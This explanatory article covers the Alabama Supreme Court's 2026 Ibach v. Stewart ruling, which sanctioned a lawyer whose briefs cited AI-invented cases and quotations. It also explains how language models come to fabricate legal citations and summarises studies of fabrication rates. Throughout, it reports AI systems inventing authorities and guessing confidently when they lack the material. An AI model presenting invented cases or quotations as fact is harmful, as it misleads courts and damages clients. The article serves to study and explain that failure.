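# Ibach v. Stewart: the Alabama Supreme Court's sanctions over AI-fabricated case citations

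## The case, and how appeals and legal citations work

On April 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Alabama dismissed an appeal in a family dispute over two trusts and penalized W. Perry Hall of Mobile, the lawyer who filed the appeal, because his briefs relied on court decisions and quotations that do not exist. Hall admitted using artificial intelligence (AI) to obtain them. The main account of the case is the court's opinion, by Justice Chris McCool (2026), *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*. It is 54 pages long, including separate writings by four justices, one of whom is McCool.

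In legal writing, an authority is a case, statute or scholarly work that a lawyer cites to support an argument. McCool called the bad citations "hallucinations," which he defined as "fake authorities created by an AI system." Outside the courts, the word refers more broadly to any false content that an AI system presents as fact. In Hall's briefs, that includes invented quotations from real cases as well as invented cases. McCool wrote that the citations "appear to be" hallucinations. Hall admitted that many of them came from AI, but the opinion makes no finding about which tool he used or whether it produced every error in the briefs.

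*Alabama Supreme Court Sends Clear Message on AI Misuse in Legal Briefs* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Alabama Workers' Comp Blawg, described *Ibach* as the court's first major warning to lawyers about AI. Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026), another firm's digest of the weekly releases, placed the ruling in a national "chorus" of such decisions. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of rulings on AI-invented material in court cases, had counted 1,522 by the end of May 2026. Two Alabama rulings in his list date from May 21, but both came from a federal trial court rather than the Alabama Supreme Court. The Alabama Supreme Court may issue more such rulings, since Justice Mendheim noted in his separate opinion in *Ibach* that several similar cases were already before it.

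### The family and the two trusts

In a trust, one person, the settlor, transfers property to a trustee, who must manage it for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. Edward and Betty Stewart each had a living trust, which is a trust set up during the settlor's lifetime. In this case, the settlor could revoke the trust at any time before death. The two trust documents were identical except for the swapped names. Both specified Illinois law as the governing law, which later gave the parties another issue to argue in an Alabama court.

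Under the original terms of Betty's trust, her two children, Bruce Stewart and Patricia Stewart Campbell, were to share equally in what remained at her death. If either child died before her, that child's descendants would take the share. Patricia died in September 2017, so under those terms her two children, Laurie Ibach and Mark, stood to inherit her half. (The case caption calls him Mark Stewart and the first sentence of the opinion calls him Mark Campbell; the difference is not explained.) But Betty could amend the trust in writing, and she did so several times. One amendment left everything to Bruce.

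Edward had died in 2009, so nobody could revoke his trust any longer, and its property had split into a "marital" and a "non-marital" share. He had given Betty a power of appointment, which is a right to decide who receives property that belongs to someone else's trust. Her power was general over the marital share but narrower over the non-marital share, where she could exercise it only by will. She directed the non-marital share to Bruce.

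In October 2017, a month after their mother's death, Laurie and Mark wrote to Betty and Bruce, asking as beneficiaries for information about the trusts. They were told in November that Betty was the only beneficiary of Edward's trust while she lived, and that the grandchildren had no right to the information. They asked again in December and in April 2018. Betty died in August 2023, and on August 24 Bruce told Laurie by text message that the amendments had removed her and Mark. Their lawyer sent a demand letter that November, and Bruce's lawyer gave the same answer.

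The grandchildren sued Bruce, their uncle and the trustee, in the Mobile Circuit Court on July 12, 2024. They alleged that he had exerted undue influence over Betty, that she had lacked the mental capacity to make the amendments, and that he had breached the trust and wrongfully interfered with an inheritance they expected. Bruce asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He mainly argued that they had missed the deadline for suing, which is set by a statute of limitations, because they had known since 2017 that they were not beneficiaries.

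The grandchildren argued that if Bruce hid the amendments until August 2023, the limitations period should not run against them for the years in which they could not have known. Lawyers say that such concealment "tolls" the statute. The two sides also disagreed about which deadline applied. Section 19-3B-604(a) of the Alabama Code gives a person who wants to contest a trust's validity either two years from the settlor's death or six months from the day the trustee sends a copy of the trust with a formal notice. The grandchildren said that their claims were not contests of that kind and fell under the ordinary two-year limit for civil wrongs, together with a separate provision that keeps the period in fraud cases from running until the injured person discovers the fraud. Bruce replied that a claim of undue influence does attack the trust's validity, and that he could not have fraudulently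 concealed anything from people to whom he owed no duty as trustee.

On December 30, 2024, the circuit court ruled for Bruce on every claim, holding that all of them came too late. McCool reports that conclusion without the reasoning behind it, which would have helped because the timing differs between the two trusts. Counted from the settlors' deaths alone, two years had run out in 2011 for Edward's trust but had not run out for Betty's when the grandchildren sued. The grandchildren therefore had a real legal question to appeal, whatever their chances of winning.

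### What the appeal was for

In an appeal, judges hear no witnesses and take no new evidence. They review the record, meaning the papers that were before the trial court, to decide whether that court made an error serious enough to undo its judgment. Justice Sellers described his review of *Ibach* in roughly this way, saying he had gone through the facts, the record and the briefs and looked for error by the trial court. The judges affirm, or uphold, the judgment if they find no error, and can reverse it if they find one. A dismissal ends the appeal without a decision on either side's arguments.

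The parties present most of their arguments in writing, in a fixed order. The appellant, the party who appeals, files an opening brief that describes the alleged errors and the law that supports those claims. The appellee, the party who defends the judgment, files a brief in response. The appellant then files the final brief, called a reply brief. In *Ibach*, the appellants were Laurie and Mark, with Hall as their lawyer, and the appellee was Bruce.

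The order in which briefs are filed affects who can catch a false citation. An opponent has every reason to look for faults in the opening brief, and Bruce's lawyers did report that it cited invented authorities. But the opponent doesn't normally file another brief after the reply. As McCool pointed out, Bruce had already filed his only brief when Hall's reply arrived, so the court had to sort through the reply's citations alone.

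The main dates from the lawsuit to the decision are these:

- July 12, 2024: Laurie and Mark sue Bruce in the Mobile Circuit Court.
- October 2024: The circuit court holds a hearing on Bruce's request for summary judgment.
- December 30, 2024: The circuit court rules for Bruce.
- 2025: The appeal enters the Supreme Court's docket as number SC-2025-0106, and the three briefs follow.
- January 26, 2026: The justices issue a show-cause order, which requires Hall to appear and explain why they should not penalize him.
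- February 2, 2026: Hall asks to withdraw from the case.
- February 4, 2026: At the hearing Hall admits the misuse of AI and apologizes.
- February 6, 2026: Vaughan Drinkard, who had represented the grandchildren at trial, asks the court to let both sides file supplemental briefs.
- February 9, 2026: Hall reports that he has delivered a check for $17,200 to Bruce's lawyers, their estimate of what the false authorities had cost.
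- April 24, 2026: The court dismisses the appeal and announces the penalties.

### Why judges depend on the lawyers' citations

Courts in the United States decide cases largely by precedent. A judge looks at how earlier courts resolved similar disputes, and the decisions of a higher court bind the lower courts in the same state. There are far too many decisions for a judge to research each case from scratch. The parties choose the questions, and their lawyers cite the relevant cases. In his separate opinion, McCool quoted a federal appeals court's statement in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) that judges rely on "good briefing to narrow and clarify the issues."

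Judges check what lawyers give them, and in a close case they and their staff will read well beyond the briefs, but they decline to build a party's argument. The Alabama Supreme Court said in *Dykes v. Lane Trucking, Inc.* in 1994 that it is "not the function of this Court to do a party's legal ..." Both Bruce's lawyers and McCool cited that decision against Hall. The reason is partly workload and partly fairness, since a court that repaired one side's brief would be working against the other side.

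A month before *Ibach*, a federal court in Alabama rejected the idea that a false citation does little harm when the principle behind it is sound. In *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026), an order about another lawyer's filing, the judge wrote that courts must be able to rely on the particular authorities that parties cite, "not simply the broad principles of law they state." In the trust dispute, for example, Bruce could accept the broad principle that concealment can stop the clock and still win, because he argued that he had owed his niece and nephew no duty to tell them anything. An earlier decision on similar facts might settle the matter, but it would have to be a real decision that the judges could read.

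### How to read a citation

American lawyers cite cases in a compressed but simple form. For example, the full citation for *Dykes*, including the page that contains the remark about legal research, is *Dykes v. Lane Trucking, Inc.*, 652 So. 2d 248, 251 (Ala. 1994).

| Part | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| *Dykes v. Lane Trucking, Inc.* | The case name, which lawyers also call its style |
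| 652 | The volume |
| So. 2d | The series of books: *Southern Reporter*, second series |
| 248 | The page on which the decision begins |
| 251 | The pinpoint citation: the exact page that supports the lawyer's point |
| Ala. | The court, here the Alabama Supreme Court |
| 1994 | The year of the decision |

The volume, series and first page together form the reporter citation, named after the "reporters," the long-running sets of books in which publishers print court decisions. Most lawyers now read the decisions on a screen but still identify them by volume and page. *Ibach* itself did not yet have a volume and page in April, so when the justices quoted one another's opinions they wrote "___ So. 3d at ___", leaving blanks for the numbers.

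A citation therefore identifies a decision twice, by name and by location. If the citation is genuine, both identify the same decision, so a reader who opens volume 652 of the second series of the *Southern Reporter* to page 248 finds *Dykes*. The remaining details allow further checks, since the pinpoint page has to fall within the decision and the court and year have to match. A case is nonexistent if no decision matches both the name and the reporter citation, though either may well match a real decision by itself. Surnames recur, especially in litigation over estates, and a real case with the right name may come from another state or century.

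The location half misleads for a different reason. Many reporters are regional, so a single volume contains decisions from several states. In volume 937 of the *North Eastern Reporter*, second series (N.E.2d), an Indiana decision once appeared at page 1259, a Massachusetts tax case begins at page 1266, and an Ohio case about public records begins at page 1274. Volume 646 of the *Southern Reporter*, second series, likewise has an Alabama decision about a life insurance company at page 592 and a Louisiana dispute over mineral rights at page 948.

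Each volume prints decisions one after another with few gaps, so a made-up volume and page number will usually land inside a real case. Page 953 of that same volume 646, for example, falls within the Louisiana dispute, although no case begins there. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone that a citation is false and has to open the volume to see whose case is there. The abbreviation for the court also matters, because "So. 2d" doesn't show whether a decision comes from Alabama or Louisiana. Some states also publish their own series, and lawyers then give two citations for one decision. The Massachusetts tax case just mentioned is both 78 Mass. App. Ct. 352 and 937 N.E.2d 1266.

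After the year, a lawyer will often add another parenthesis with a short quotation or a summary of what the court decided. This saves the judge from opening every case, but only if the judge can trust it. Courts use the same devices in their own opinions, so readers can trace a rule back through earlier decisions. For example, the Stewart family disagreed about when a person should have discovered a fraud. In *Liberty National Life Insurance Co. v. Parker* (1997), the Alabama Supreme Court wrote that this is generally a question for a jury, and cited page 458 of its 1993 decision in *Kelly v. Connecticut Mutual Life Insurance Co.* That page makes the same point in a sentence quoted from page 295 of *Vandegrift v. Lagrone*, a 1985 decision.

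## Why language models invent legal cases

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The model can write a correctly formatted citation without consulting the cited volume. Some products also search real documents, but the basic process has no step that checks whether a case exists.

### One token at a time

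A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may divide into D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes the central operation in this calculation, self-attention, which sets how much weight each earlier token carries. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

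*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that a setting called temperature controls how the program chooses a continuation. At zero, the program always chooses the most probable one, and at higher settings it chooses less probable ones more often. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but the most probable continuation can still be false.

One of the invented cases in Hall's briefs is *Ex parte United Serv. Auto. Ass'n*, 78 So. 3d 979, 983-84 (Ala. 2011). The court's opinion does not reproduce his prompts, but a language model could arrive at such a citation like this:

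1. The text has just stated a legal rule and ends with "See," so a case name is very likely to come next. Many Alabama Supreme Court cases have names that begin with "Ex parte," and those tokens get a high probability.
2. A party's name has to follow. The United Services Automobile Association is an insurer that turns up in a lot of litigation.
3. After the name comes a volume number, then the abbreviation of a series that prints Alabama decisions, such as "So. 3d."
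4. A page number follows, and after it a slightly higher one for the pinpoint citation.
5. A parenthesis with a court and a year completes the citation.

A language model can produce a plausible continuation at every step of a citation. By the time it reaches the page number, it has already written the case name, and the citation format requires a number whether or not the case exists. It can then produce a quotation in the same way, since judges' prose also has familiar patterns.

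### Regular forms and rare facts

Language models are first trained to predict the next word of existing text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that this text isn't labeled true or false. Spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so a model trained on enough text rarely gets them wrong. Rare, arbitrary facts follow no such pattern. OpenAI compares them to pets' birthdays, which no program could work out from any number of photographs.

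The location of a case is a fact of this kind. Nothing about the parties in *Dykes v. Lane Trucking* implies that their case begins on page 248 of volume 652. A model can get that right only if it appeared in the training text, and usually only if it appeared there often.

Kalai and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. They compare writing a statement with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In their imagined test, half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any model can take the test if it counts a statement as valid whenever its own probability for that statement exceeds a set threshold. They prove that

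error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model's output passes the threshold and how often the training text does. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. V/E is also small when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, and a case in the second series of the *Southern Reporter*, which has nearly 1,000 volumes, has hundreds of thousands of wrong locations. So a model that can't tell true page numbers from false ones will also write false ones.

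How often this happens depends on how rare the facts are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. This extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gives references to nonexistent articles as an example of the problem.

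The result may seem odd, because the model did see those birthdays once. But the share of facts seen once also serves as an estimate of how much is missing, a method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a large sample keeps turning up people whom it mentions only once, there must be many others whom it missed altogether. About their birthdays the model has learned only what a date looks like. In full, the bound is

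error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the third term comes to about half a percentage point. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method whose error rate stays close to s, so the bound can't be raised much.

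Case law has many such rare facts. Lawyers cite a few landmark decisions constantly, while an ordinary appellate ruling may appear in only a handful of documents. As one would expect, Dahl and colleagues found that models do better on more prominent cases and courts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the joint paper, Vempala called the work behind the theorem "entirely theoretical." The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is only partly true of citations, because knowing the volume number narrows down the year.

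### Why models guess

A finished product can still avoid inventing things. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. After pretraining, developers try to make a model's answers more useful and accurate in a second stage called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training partly because of how the field grades its models.

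Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know."

OpenAI illustrates the effect by comparing two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone would put the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the grading caused the errors.

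As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target in their instructions. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, a correct one would earn one point and "I don't know" would score zero. Guessing would then raise the expected score only if the model had more than a 90% chance of being right. This is closer to a lawyer's situation, where an invented case can do far more harm than the extra research that follows an honest "I found nothing".

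The user's question can make a model more likely to invent a case. Dahl and colleagues found that models often accept a false legal premise in a question and answer as though it were true. A lawyer who asks for an Alabama case holding that a trustee's concealment pauses the time limit for suing assumes that such a case exists.

Restrepo and colleagues propose a different mechanism, a tipping point at which a model that has been producing sound legal analysis switches to fabrication. In their worked example, the switch comes after six correct tokens. The example uses a drastically simplified model in which they represent each of four kinds of content with three numbers they chose. It shows that such a switch is possible in principle, but it is an open question whether this mechanism explains the behavior of real systems.

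### The right year for a case that never existed

Hall's reply brief contains some evidence of what the software had learned. For seven of its invented cases, McCool identified the real decision printed at the cited volume and page. The table compares each invented case with the real one.

| Location cited | State and year in the brief | State and year of the decision printed there |
|---|---|---|
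| 78 So. 3d 979 | Alabama, 2011 | Alabama, 2011 |
| 157 So. 2d 299 | Alabama, 1963 | Louisiana, 1963 |
| 646 So. 2d 953 | Alabama, 1994 | Louisiana, 1994 |
| 837 N.W.2d 201 | Michigan, 2013 | Iowa, 2013 |
| 885 N.W.2d 345 | Minnesota, 2016 | South Dakota, 2016 |
| 136 N.E.3d 748 | Massachusetts, 2019 | New York, 2019 |
| 217 A.3d 845 | Pennsylvania, 2019 | Pennsylvania, 2019 |

The year is right all seven times, but the state only twice. McCool does not mention this, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely is that volume numbers and years are closely linked in the training text. Publishers fill a volume with decisions from about the same time, so nearly every genuine citation to volume 837 of the *North Western Reporter*, second series, gives the year as 2013. A model can learn that link from citations to any case in the volume, but it can learn which case begins on a given page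 only from citations to that case.

The state is harder to get right because each of these series covers several, but the state in all seven citations is one whose decisions the series prints. The pinpoint pages also look natural. Each is three to eight pages after the first page, about where a lawyer would expect the key passage of a short opinion. McCool noted that the South Dakota decision printed at the location given in the Minnesota example has no page 351, the pinpoint cited.

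Seven citations are a small sample, and McCool did not say what is printed at the locations of the other invented cases. The pattern also does not identify the software, since any model trained on a large amount of American case law could have produced it.

The court never names Hall's tool in its opinion. In a footnote to the reply brief, Hall mentioned "an AI research tool" that had summarized commentary, but he was explaining misquotations from two journal articles, not the invented cases. He may have used a general chatbot, a legal product with a search function or more than one program, so it is impossible to know which of the error rates researchers have measured, if any, applies to his briefs.

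### What a search changes

Many legal products now use retrieval-augmented generation, which makes a model less dependent on what it learned in training. The system first uses the lawyer's question to search a collection of documents, such as a database of court decisions. It then adds the passages it finds to the question, and the model answers from the combined text. If the search has found the right case, that text includes the real name, volume and page, and copying them is usually the most probable continuation.

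This should reduce the number of invented cases, but the system can still go wrong at each stage. The search may return a document on the right subject but with the wrong rule. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, gives the example of a person who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the appeal deadline is 30 days. A system might say yes and cite the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real and deals with appeal deadlines, but the next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so checking only that the source exists would not catch the error.

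The model may also misread a document that the search correctly returned. A judicial opinion describes the losing side's arguments, summarizes earlier rulings and sometimes includes a dissent, and the model may present any of these as the court's holding. Taranukhin and Shwartz list this among eight kinds of failure, most of which can occur when the cited source is genuine. Others include applying the wrong state's law and relying on a rule that a legislature has since changed. A system can also cite a real case for a proposition that the case doesn't support at all. Hall's reply brief has errors of this last kind, such as citing a school-funding decision for a rule about trustees, although nobody has shown that a retrieval tool produced them.

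If the search finds too little, the model should say so. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite research by Joren and colleagues in which leading models often gave false answers instead of declining when they had insufficient material. The models also became more confident as the researchers added more material, even though it was still insufficient. So a partly successful search could produce a more confident error than no search. Kalai and colleagues also say their analysis applies to models that search.

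Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that Charlotin's database had grown to 2,203 matters by October 19, and that 933 of them involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support. The database doesn't show how many of those errors came from retrieval tools, but at least one recent case involved such a tool. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, someone filing in a federal court in New York relied on Westlaw's AI tool for statements of law and admitted not checking them.

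### How often it happens

The first systematic measurements are now mainly of historical interest. Dahl and colleagues asked four models about a random sample of cases from all three levels of the federal courts. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what the court had held or how the case related to another precedent. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The researchers generally kept the temperature at zero, so random variation in the output doesn't explain the errors.

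Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) then tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, some of which vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering or damning analysis afterwards. According to Demir, the tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries. That is much lower than 58%, but the team had widened the definition of a hallucination to suit these tools, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much retrieval helped.

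Both studies used questions as prompts, whereas Hall was writing briefs. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) came closer to his situation. The researchers collected court filings that contained AI-invented citations, reconstructed 92 prompts that might have produced them, and gave the prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each of which had once been the default free version. The models wrote legal documents with more than 8,000 case citations in total, which the researchers checked against CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

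About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page. They did not count invented quotations from real cases or misstated holdings, so the full error rates must be higher.

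These percentages are per citation, and a brief has many citations. If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one false one at GPT-4o's rate and about an 87% chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in the more obscure parts of an argument, which would make these figures somewhat too high.

It isn't clear why the rate rose. Newer models' use of more obscure cases can't alone explain the increase. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks, with a median of over 500 citations each in other decisions, and later models cited a wider range. But GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases, with a median as low as 105, and had the lowest error rate. OpenAI had written in September 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models. That may well be true of other subjects, but the legal results show that such an improvement need not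 extend to case citations.

In October 2026, Demir tested guessing more directly. He used the test portion of CaseHOLD, which gives a model passages from American court opinions and asks it to choose the missing description of a cited case's holding from five options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, and he added a sixth option, "none of these," to every item. When the correct holding was gone, six text-generating models still chose one of the wrong holdings, at rates ranging from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81% of the time, although it had answered 75% of the original questions correctly.

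Choosing from a list is easier to score than writing a brief, but it is less like real work. Demir also tested mostly small, inexpensive models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. They do fit the argument about grading, because most of these models rarely declined to answer even when that was one of the options.

Demir also tested "decision models," which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the items that had no correct one. But it answered "none of these" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was among the options, compared with less than 8% for every text-generating model. A lawyer using a tool that cautious would miss fewer false authorities but spend more time looking up cases it wrongly rejected.

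## What was false in the two briefs

In his two briefs, Hall cited 14 cases that do not exist, misquoted 12 real cases and two journal articles, and relied on seven other real sources for points they do not support. McCool went through the errors one at a time over about twenty pages of the opinion but did not add them up, so the totals below come from counting his examples.

| Error | Opening brief | Reply brief | Both, without repeats |
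|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Real case with a false quotation | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Real case, not quoted, that does not support the point | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Misquoted journal article | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Official comment that does not support the point | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 35 |

Each authority counts once per brief, however often Hall cited it, and only under its most serious error. A case he both misquoted and misdescribed is therefore in the row for false quotations. Three authorities have errors in both briefs, so the last column is smaller than the sum of the other two.

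Whether to count the reply's citation to *Janowiak v. Tiesi* as a real case is debatable. The case is a 2010 Illinois appellate decision, and Hall correctly cited it in the opening brief as 932 N.E.2d 569. In the reply he cited it as 937 N.E.2d 1259, which was once the location of an Indiana court's withdrawn opinion. A strict count would make this a tenth nonexistent case in the reply. It is counted as real here because the name, court and year were right and Hall had already given the correct location.

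The figures for the opening brief are probably less complete than those for the reply. For the opening brief, McCool quoted excerpts from the brief in which Bruce's lawyers reported the errors, and those lawyers were mainly answering arguments. The court itself checked the reply. The two zeros in the opening-brief column may therefore only mean that nobody listed such errors. We also can't calculate an error rate, because McCool wrote that most of the authorities in the briefs were misquoted or nonexistent but did not list the sound ones.

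He also called the number of bad citations "astounding." Charlotin's database allows a rough comparison, since it records how many fabricated, misquoted, misrepresented or outdated authorities each matter involved. Of 50 rulings he dated between March 31 and April 8, 2026, *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, from a federal court in Arizona, had the most fabricated cases, with six. Charlotin may count differently, but 14 is high by that standard.

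### Cases that do not exist

On page 21 of the opening brief, Hall cited and quoted *In re Trust of Eickhoff*, supposedly a 2022 decision of the Nebraska Court of Appeals on the same kind of trust dispute. Bruce's lawyers could not find it, and found criminal cases from the Iowa Supreme Court at the volume and page Hall gave.

Most of the other invented cases in that brief were supposedly from Alabama. Across both briefs, Hall attributed six of the 14 to the Alabama Supreme Court, the court he was writing to. The six include *Sowell v. Estate of Smith* (2009) and *Ex parte Deepwater Horizon* (2017).

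Hall cited the nine nonexistent cases 19 times in the reply. He cited *Hughes v. Glover*, supposedly a 1963 Alabama decision, five times, more than any of the others. On page 15 he said it rejected a time-limit defense because of "fraudulent concealment." On page 28 he quoted a full sentence from it saying, in effect, that a wrongdoer can't rely on a delay his own fraud caused. An Illinois appellate court decided a real *Hughes v. Glover* in the 1890s (McCool gives 1893 in the text and 1894 in a footnote), but that case has nothing to do with this principle. The page Hall cited falls within *Bonvillian v. Klein*, a Louisiana case about damage to a car.

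For seven of the nine, McCool found a real case with the same or nearly the same name:

| Case as cited in the reply | Real case with that name |
|---|---|
| *Hughes v. Glover*, Alabama, 1963 | Illinois, 1890s |
| *Ex parte United Serv. Auto. Ass'n*, Alabama, 2011 | South Carolina, 2005: underinsured-motorist benefits |
| *Deroy v. Estate of Baron*, Massachusetts, 2019 | Connecticut, 2012 |
| *In re Estate of Lewy*, Minnesota, 2016 | Illinois, 2018: a caretaker convicted of battery |
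| *In re Estate of Mankowski*, Illinois, 2019 | Illinois, 2014: a widow's suit against a hospital and a doctor |
| *Gilbert v. Murdock*, Alabama, 1994 | North Carolina, 1802: enslaved people |
| *In re Estate of Mueller*, Illinois, 1993 | Illinois, 1995: the rule that a killer cannot inherit from the victim |
| *In re Estate of Domhoff*, Pennsylvania, 2019 | None found |
| *In re Estate of Ruesing*, Michigan, 2013 | None mentioned |

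Gilbert and Mueller are common surnames, but a match on both parties in *Deroy v. Estate of Baron* is hard to attribute to chance. That name most likely came from the real case, directly or through a model's training text. None of the seven years matches the real case of the same name, but every year McCool could check matched the cited volume. The names seem to have come from a different source than the cited locations and years.

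UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says there is still no settled way to classify such errors. It reports that Lexis, one of the two main American legal databases, plans to label suspect citations in one of four ways: a fictional citation, a fictional name on a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, or a fictional holding from a real case. *Hughes v. Glover* doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because its name and location are both real but belong to two different cases.

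Many of the invented cases closely match the Stewart family's dispute. Hall described *Domhoff* as a fraud claim about concealed amendments. In *Lewy*, he said, a fiduciary (someone legally bound to act in another's interest, such as a trustee) had suppressed an amendment and failed to notify anyone. *Mankowski* supposedly let beneficiaries sue over earlier self-dealing once the person who created the trust had died. A genuine search rarely turns up so many close matches, and that alone might have made an experienced reader suspicious.

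Together these cases gave the impression of national agreement on the main legal question, whether the short deadline for trust contests applied. On pages 13 and 14, Hall cited Illinois, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania decisions in three consecutive sentences. The Illinois quotation was false, and the other two cases do not exist. On page 15 he wrote that "every jurisdiction to consider it" had rejected Bruce's position, and on page 18 he cited nonexistent cases from Minnesota and Michigan. McCool did not say what real courts have held on the question, so Hall's position may have had some support, but none of it came from these five citations.

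### Real cases with invented quotations

*Ex parte Seabol* is a real Alabama Supreme Court decision from 2000, and Hall gave the correct citation every time. The court considered whether a realtor had reasonably relied on what his attorney and banker told him. Hall cited the case for the rule that the deadline for suing is paused when a fiduciary hides facts. The opinion does not discuss that rule.

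Hall also quoted *Seabol* inconsistently. In the opening brief, he quoted it as saying that a fiduciary relationship "imposes an obligation to disclose material facts." Bruce's lawyers answered that those words appear nowhere in the opinion. In the reply, Hall twice used a differently worded sentence that referred to "a duty to disclose," and he added a second quotation, "trust depends on full transparency." The court could not find any of these quotations, and the wording would not have changed between briefs if Hall had copied it from the opinion.

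*Auto-Owners Insurance Co. v. Abston* (2001) did Hall's clients more harm. He quoted it as saying that a jury should decide when a person discovered a fraud if the evidence allows more than one answer. The quotation is false, and the Alabama Supreme Court ruled the other way. A jury had awarded David Abston $1 million in a dispute over $2,000 of medical expenses, according to FindLaw's copy of the decision. The insurer argued that the judge should never have sent the claims to the jury, and the court agreed. On the fraud claim, according to Bruce's lawyers, it held that the time limit had expired as a matter of law.

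They then used the real *Abston* against the grandchildren. In that decision the clock started once the plaintiff knew facts that would lead a reasonably careful person to investigate, and Bruce argued that the grandchildren had known enough in 2017. Hall did not cite *Abston* in any passage McCool quoted from the reply. But he did include a very similar sentence, again beginning with whether "the evidence supports more than one inference," and this time he attributed it to *Kelly v. Connecticut Mutual Life Insurance Co.*

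*Kelly* was a much better choice. The quoted sentence isn't in it either, but *Kelly* and *Liberty National Life Insurance Co. v. Parker*, which Hall also misquoted, do leave the date of discovery to the jury. Hall had found the right pages of both cases and could have quoted real sentences that helped him.

Even there, the false words could have mattered. In the version attributed to *Parker*, discovery is generally a jury question, "particularly where a fiduciary relationship exists." The matching sentence McCool quoted from the real opinion does not contain that phrase. Whether Bruce owed the grandchildren a fiduciary duty was one of the main disputes in the case, so the invented phrase strengthened their argument on a central issue.

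Nine of the 12 misquoted cases are decisions of the Alabama Supreme Court. Hall introduced one false quotation, attributed to *Ex parte Bufkin*, with the words "As the Alabama Supreme Court has emphasized," and another, attributed to *Ex parte Ryals*, with "As this Court has held." *Ryals* concerns appellate review, the subject he cited it for, but *Bufkin* does not support his point about summary judgment, because it arose from a trial court's refusal to dismiss a lawsuit.

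At least one error seems to predate the appeal. In an argument about trust contests, Hall attributed a quotation to *Ex parte Helms* (2003) that does not appear in it. *Helms* is about a will, and Bruce's lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs had already misdescribed it to the trial court as a trust case. McCool did not say who wrote that earlier filing or whether AI was involved. The real decision was also a poor choice for plaintiffs who claimed that Betty had lacked mental capacity, because the court held that a person can be competent to make a will while being unable to handle everyday business.

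In *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*, a report for Yellowhammer News, Brauner puts the total at "dozens of cases and quotations which did not exist." That is accurate if it means cases and quotations combined. Besides the 14 nonexistent cases, McCool's examples include 16 different false quotations attributed to real cases.

### Genuine sources on other subjects

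Hall cited *Ex parte James* twice for the rule that the law presumes a fiduciary's self-dealing to be improper. The Alabama Supreme Court decided that case on May 31, 2002, and it was about paying for public schools, not trustees. Robelen (2002) reported in *Alabama Court Refrains From Ordering Equity Remedy* that a group of poor school systems had sued over funding, and that the court ruled 7–1 that they should seek any further remedy from the legislature.

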